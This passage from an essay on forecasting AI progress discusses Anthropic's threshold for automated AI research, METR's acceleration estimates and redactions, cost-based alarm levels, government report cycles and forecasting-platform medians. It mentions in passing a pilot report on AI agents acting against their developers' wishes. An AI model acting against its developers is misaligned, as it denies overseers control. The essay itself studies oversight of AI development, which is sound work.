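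A forecaster can check how much her choice of precedent matters. Stevanović gave two AI models, Claude and ChatGPT, the same economic data and asked them to forecast 2021 inflation. In some runs he told them that they were economists who had worked since the early 1970s, and in others that they had started in the mid-2000s. With the data available in January 2021, the "experienced" economists forecast 3.9% on average and the "young" ones 2.4%. By October the gap had shrunk to 0.4 points.

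The AI models had learned the true outcome in training, so their forecasts are not evidence of skill. The gap between the forecasts is informative only if that knowledge affected both roles equally, but mentioning the 1970s may have led the models to draw on more commentary about 2021. The exercise would be cleaner for a future date. Someone forecasting AI timelines could run it with the 2024 speed-up as the precedent, then with a past slowdown, and publish the two dates. If they are ten years apart, readers will know that her forecast depends mostly on which episode she thinks is repeating.

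## Setting revision rules for AI companies, governments and forecasting bodies

A forecaster who decides case by case whether a surprise matters can always find a reason to wait for more data. An organisation can limit that freedom by writing down in advance what evidence will change its forecast and what it will then do. Anthropic had such a rule in 2026, and the public record of how it applied the rule is unusually detailed.

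### Anthropic's threshold

The rule is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for managing severe risks from its models. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic can meet the policy's threshold for automated AI research in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to double the pace of progress, which Anthropic defines as making two years of progress at the earlier rate within one year. The doubling can be observed or expected, but AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must look likely to bring more acceleration.

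| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | METR criticises Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it |
| 8 July | The current version of the policy takes effect |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes a new risk report and puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that it may notice a large acceleration only afterwards |
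| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened once, and that it may soon meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes a review of the August report, and its own estimate that progress is about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | Anthropic writes that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably does not meet the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic declares the threshold met, based on future models and its overall rate of progress |

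The last two entries are compatible, because the first concerns one model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole.

In its May review, METR (2026) also criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey and counting a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly for reasons Anthropic hadn't given, and asked for more indicators that move early. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February.

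The August estimate was much closer to the threshold than the public wording implied. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one early indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

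### What a rule based on observation would have done

If the policy had counted only observed progress, Anthropic would not have met the threshold on any date in the table. The August figure was at most 1.97. METR's main benchmark estimate in November was 1.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This estimate compares the growth of Anthropic's version of the Epoch index since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half.

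A near miss like this means little when the measurement is so uncertain. The 95% interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If we read it roughly as a probability distribution, there was about a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. A rule with a fixed cut-off at 2 treats 1.97 and 1.2 the same, although they should raise very different levels of concern.

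The one-year definition also builds in a delay. Suppose the pace of progress rises steadily over twelve months to three times its old rate. Average progress over the year is then twice the old rate, so an observer declares a doubling at the end of the year, when the pace has already tripled and six months after it doubled. Model releases lengthen the delay because a model's scores reflect research the company did months before.

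A rule that counts expectations can remove this delay, but only if the company makes a forecast and acts on it. The wording was already in force in August, so an estimate of 1.97 and a growing role for AI should have led Anthropic to ask whether the ratio would pass 2 within a few months. Anthropic had one argument for holding back, which was that it was fairly confident factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. METR later agreed that such factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

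Outsiders cannot easily check the November declaration because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Some public evidence supports the expectation, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But if progress slows in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the company's forecast was wrong or was for a later date. A better statement would give the probability that the ratio is already above 2 and the probability that it will be above 2 within six months.

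It is also unclear what the declaration changed. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity, strengthen its security and test its models' alignment more systematically. It recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. A threshold is much less useful if nobody has decided what to do when it is met, and on 10 November Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting this one.

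### Setting the alarm level by costs

How sure an organisation needs to be depends on what it would do next. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the extra harm from failing to act when the break is real. If p is the probability of a break, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p > C / (C + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the level is 1/10, or 10%. Different actions have different levels, so one organisation needs several. The ratios below are invented.

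| Action | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act when the probability of a break exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Re-estimate the trend ahead of schedule | 49 | 2% |
| Start building a safeguard early | 9 | 10% |
| Delay a model's release by three months | 1.5 | 40% |

One alarm from the noisy break test that Ho and colleagues simulated would raise the probability from 5% to about 11%. That is high enough to justify starting work on the safeguard but far too low to justify delaying a release. At the 40% chance that Anthropic's ratio had passed 2, the case for delaying a release would be about as strong as the case for going ahead.

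The formula assumes that the organisation has to decide now, but waiting can do less harm if better evidence is coming soon. In the nine-to-one case, suppose a decisive test is three months away and a three-month delay would cause a quarter of the harm of missing the break. The expected harm is p × 2.25 from waiting and (1 − p) × 1 from acting now, so acting now is better only when p exceeds about 31%. Real tests are seldom decisive, so the right threshold is somewhere between 10% and 31%. Greenspan used similar reasoning to argue for leaving interest rates alone in 1996.

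The largest disagreements will be about M. A company that delays a product bears nearly all of C, but much of the harm from a missing safeguard falls on other people. Suppose M is nine times C for society as a whole, and the company would bear only a ninth of that harm. C and M are then equal for the company, so the formula correctly tells it to act at 50%, while the same formula gives 10% for the public. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set the ratio, or at least for the company to publish the one it uses.

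### Checking forecasts the way the Bank of England does

Setting an alarm's false alarm rate requires a record of past forecasts and errors. The Bank of England now publishes such a record, and AI forecasters could copy most of the method. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) describes the tools behind the evaluation that the Bank published in January 2026. Bank staff stored about two million records of forecasts and data, each as it stood at the time, and released their code so that outsiders can rerun the tests or apply them to other forecasts. They are also working out how to bring the results to the rate-setting committee every quarter instead of once a year.

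Standard tests need long samples, so a forecaster would have to wait years for a clear answer. Abiry and colleagues therefore add tests on a rolling window of recent forecasts. They also add the Bank's reruns of old forecasts with the true inputs, but outsiders cannot repeat these because the published code covers only the statistical tests.

The Bank's history also shows that a good evaluation may not lead to better forecasts. In 2015 its evaluation office found that the Bank's forecasts for wages and unemployment were somewhat biased and made poor use of the available information. The 2026 evaluation found that the Bank had over-predicted unemployment since 2015, and that its forecasts for wages and unemployment still made poor use of the available information. The Bank had also reviewed its recent errors every year for over a decade, with some gaps, including one during the pandemic, when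 a review would have been most useful. A useful rule would name the person who must reply to each finding and set a date by which the model must change or someone must explain why it hasn't.

This time the Bank did list changes. Its staff improved how the main model treats energy and adjusted how fast interest rates affect the economy in their policy analysis. They also monitor the economy's supply side more often now.

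#### A yearly set of short forecasts

An AI organisation could start by making ten forecasts each January of quantities that someone will measure by December. These might include the index score of the best public model, the time horizon on a named set of tasks and the combined revenue of three companies. For each, the forecaster gives a range that she thinks has an 80% chance of containing the outcome. She also records what the previous year's trend would have predicted, as a benchmark.

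If a forecaster's ten 80% ranges are well calibrated, about eight of the outcomes will fall inside them. A rule to revise when six or fewer do would give a false alarm 12% of the time, and a rule to revise at five or fewer would do so 3% of the time. If a change of pace cuts each range's chance of success to 50%, the first rule catches the change 83% of the time and the second 62%. She can choose a rule before the year starts, based on whether false alarms or missed changes would do more harm, which is much better than arguing about each miss in December.

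These rates assume that the ten outcomes are independent, but AI measures are correlated, so the true false alarm rate is higher. She can reduce the correlation by mixing benchmarks with revenue, electricity use and other quantities that depend less on any one release. The exercise takes a few weeks of work a year. Its main weakness is that somebody may forecast next December's outcomes very well and still be badly wrong about a capability ten years away.

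### Companies: evidence that outsiders cannot see

AI companies have better evidence about the pace of progress than anyone else, and more reasons to present it selectively. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that anyone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Unreleased models provide data points between public releases, and adding the latest ones raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Some informed outsiders had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, whose timeline revisions appear earlier, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

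METR's work for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 came with three quite different sets of terms:

| Published | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September: test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version |
| 20 October: review of the misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
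| 5 November: assessment of acceleration | Eleven weeks with internal data, and about fifteen interviews | Could redact any non-public information |

The first row comes from a summary by METR (2026), and the second from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

The assessment with the deepest access was also the most heavily redacted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four companies on AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, redactions hid almost nothing that mattered to the conclusions. Evidence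 about how to speed up research is far more useful to a rival, so evaluators who study acceleration should expect to publish less of it.

METR could at least describe the kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models, so readers know where they are relying on METR's judgement. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and other research.

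OpenAI has spread the work more widely, announcing agreements in November 2026 with four outside assessors, including METR and the safety organisation Apollo Research, each with its own agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Several assessors are harder to influence than one, but because each sees only part of the data, all four may miss a speed-up that shows only when someone combines computing, staffing and benchmark data.

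Two additions would make either arrangement more useful to forecasters. First, redactions could expire. A detail that would help a rival today will probably be of little use in eighteen months, and the Federal Reserve already releases its staff forecasts after five years. Second, a company could submit sealed forecasts for its next model to the evaluator, who would publish only the size and direction of the errors once the model exists. Outsiders would learn whether the company tends to underestimate its own progress without learning how it makes that progress. The company could still game this by submitting cautious forecasts and keeping better ones for itself, so the evaluator would also need to see its planning documents.

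#### Safety forecasts and investors

Anthropic made its November declaration in a filing for a sale of shares, and commercial motives can push such a forecast in either direction. Companies have to warn investors about risks and may be liable if they leave one out, so they have a reason to mention a threshold early. Fast progress is also a selling point. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that using AI to improve AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. A company has the opposite incentive in a safety report, where a high estimate brings expensive obligations.

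None of this proves that Anthropic slanted its figures. The August report and the November filing came almost three months apart, in a period of real change. But a company that gives investors, its safety staff and its data-centre planners three different dates for the same capability should have to explain the difference. The staff who make the forecast should publish it on a fixed date, and the people raising money should quote it unedited. This separation will be imperfect in any company whose forecasters own shares. A central bank has a similar problem with forecasts that assume its policy will work.

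#### A wrong input that fits the past

Outsiders who model AI progress have to guess a company's inputs, and they can guess badly for years without noticing. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind its models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and most of the recent gains had come from better algorithms.

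An example shows why this matters. Suppose a company's overall progress in a year is equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power. An outsider who thinks that it used five times as much computing power as the year before will credit better algorithms with the remaining factor of 2. If it really used only twice as much, algorithms contributed a factor of 5. Both accounts fit the past year perfectly, but they lead to different forecasts once something changes:

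| What happens next year | Outsider's forecast | Forecast with the true inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 10 times | 10 times |
| A power shortage stops growth in computing power | 2 times | 5 times |
| AI makes algorithms improve twice as fast | 20 times | 50 times |

In the last row, the yearly factor for algorithms is squared because two years of improvement happen in one. An outsider with the wrong inputs would therefore overestimate the effect of a limit on computing power and underestimate the effect of AI that speeds up research. Overestimating every model by the same factor would do less harm, since the growth rate would still be right.

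Kaplan's statement comes from a company that may prefer rules based on something other than computing power, so forecasters should want an outside check. METR has seen Anthropic's records of training compute and is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the recent acceleration. METR's conclusion agrees with the direction of Kaplan's statement but doesn't confirm the figure of 10^26.

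### Governments: how old the evidence is

Officials need a forecast they can defend in public, which usually means a formal report on a fixed cycle. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in January 2025 and again in February 2026. The panel also published shorter updates in October and November 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, began publishing a report on trends in December 2025.

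Shorter cycles make a large difference at the current pace of AI progress. If a yearly report takes two months to write, an official relying on the latest edition is using evidence that is eight months old on average, counting the two months of writing and an average of six months since publication. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it has quadrupled in that time. With a quarterly update that takes one month to write, the evidence is two and a half months old on average, and the time horizon has grown by about 50%.

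A quarterly update takes expert time, and a panel that needs many countries to agree may manage this only by covering less. It could limit the update to one page of measurements and leave the interpretation to the yearly edition. Unscheduled updates are no substitute, because people call for them after dramatic results. A government that relied on them would hear about accelerations but seldom about quiet quarters. Scheduled updates would also show when nothing had changed, which is evidence too.

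Governments also need alternative scenarios, because laws and budgets change more slowly than the evidence. A ministry could draw up its own version of the Federal Reserve's AI scenarios, give each one a probability every quarter and link that probability to a decision. For example, if the chance that AI progress runs at twice its old pace rises above 10%, the testing institute would immediately start hiring for the following year's models. Hiring early costs some salaries, but hiring a year late could leave nobody able to test the models that matter most. The scheme fails if officials assume the scenarios cover every possibility.

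Governments, unlike forecasters, can also demand the evidence. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would override the redactions, at least for the officials who read the result. But it would also make companies more careful about what their staff write down and less willing to invite evaluators in. A standing duty to report a few agreed figures in confidence would probably do less damage than a subpoena after each alarming headline, and it would produce the regular data series needed to test for a break.

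A government that tests models itself depends less on companies. But an institute that tests only models ready for release will see an acceleration later than the company does. The important date is when most of the company's employees get access to a model, because from then on it can help build its successor. METR used that date to place unreleased models on its charts, and governments could require companies to report it.

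### Forecasting platforms: questions and stale answers

Platforms depend on the wording of their questions, and "How much has AI sped up AI research?" has at least five defensible answers for one company in one year:

| What the question measures at Anthropic in 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster staff feel with the best internal model | about 12 times |
| How much more code staff produce | 8 times |
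| How much more research that code implies | about 2.8 times |
| How much faster Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising | about 1.9 times |
| The same, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The first figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The third, from a July note by METR (2026), assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that research output depends equally on code and on everything else. If the extra code is as good as the old code, an eightfold rise in code then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Only the last two rows concern the pace of progress, which is what Anthropic's policy requires. A productivity figure of 2.8 is compatible with a pace of 1.9 if experiments still have to wait for computing power.

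A good question therefore specifies the measure, the source and the date. "What ratio will METR report for Anthropic in its next assessment?" would resolve within a year or so. Asking for a number is better than asking whether the ratio will exceed 2, because if the result were close to 2, such as 1.97, the yes-or-no answer would be largely a matter of chance. The question also needs a second source in case the first one stops, as METR's time horizon chart did in May. With wording this precise, though, the platform may end up forecasting METR's method instead of AI.

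#### Old forecasts in the median

Old answers can hold back a forecasting platform's median for months, even if everyone who revisits the question responds fully to the news. Suppose 1,000 people think a capability will arrive in 2035, and then the trend breaks. Everyone who looks again changes the date to 2030, but only a random 10% look again each month. A simple median stays at 2035 until more than half have updated, which takes about seven months.

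Giving older answers less weight fixes most of this. If an answer loses half its weight every month, the updated forecasts make up 55% of the total weight after one month, and the median moves to 2030 at once. Metaculus already gives recent forecasts more weight in its headline figure, though the best rate of decay will differ between questions.

Weighting forecasters this way makes the effective crowd smaller. With these numbers, the 1,000 forecasters carry about as much information as 256 who count equally. That is enough for a popular question, but a question with 40 forecasters would effectively have about ten, and one or two enthusiasts who update every day could move it. The platform can limit their influence by capping each person's weight and by checking whether their revisions have made their forecasts more accurate on closed questions. It should also publish the plain median next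 to the weighted one. When the two are far apart, either many forecasters have not yet returned to update on recent news, or a small, active group disagrees with everyone else. Asking a random sample of the inactive forecasters to answer again would show which.
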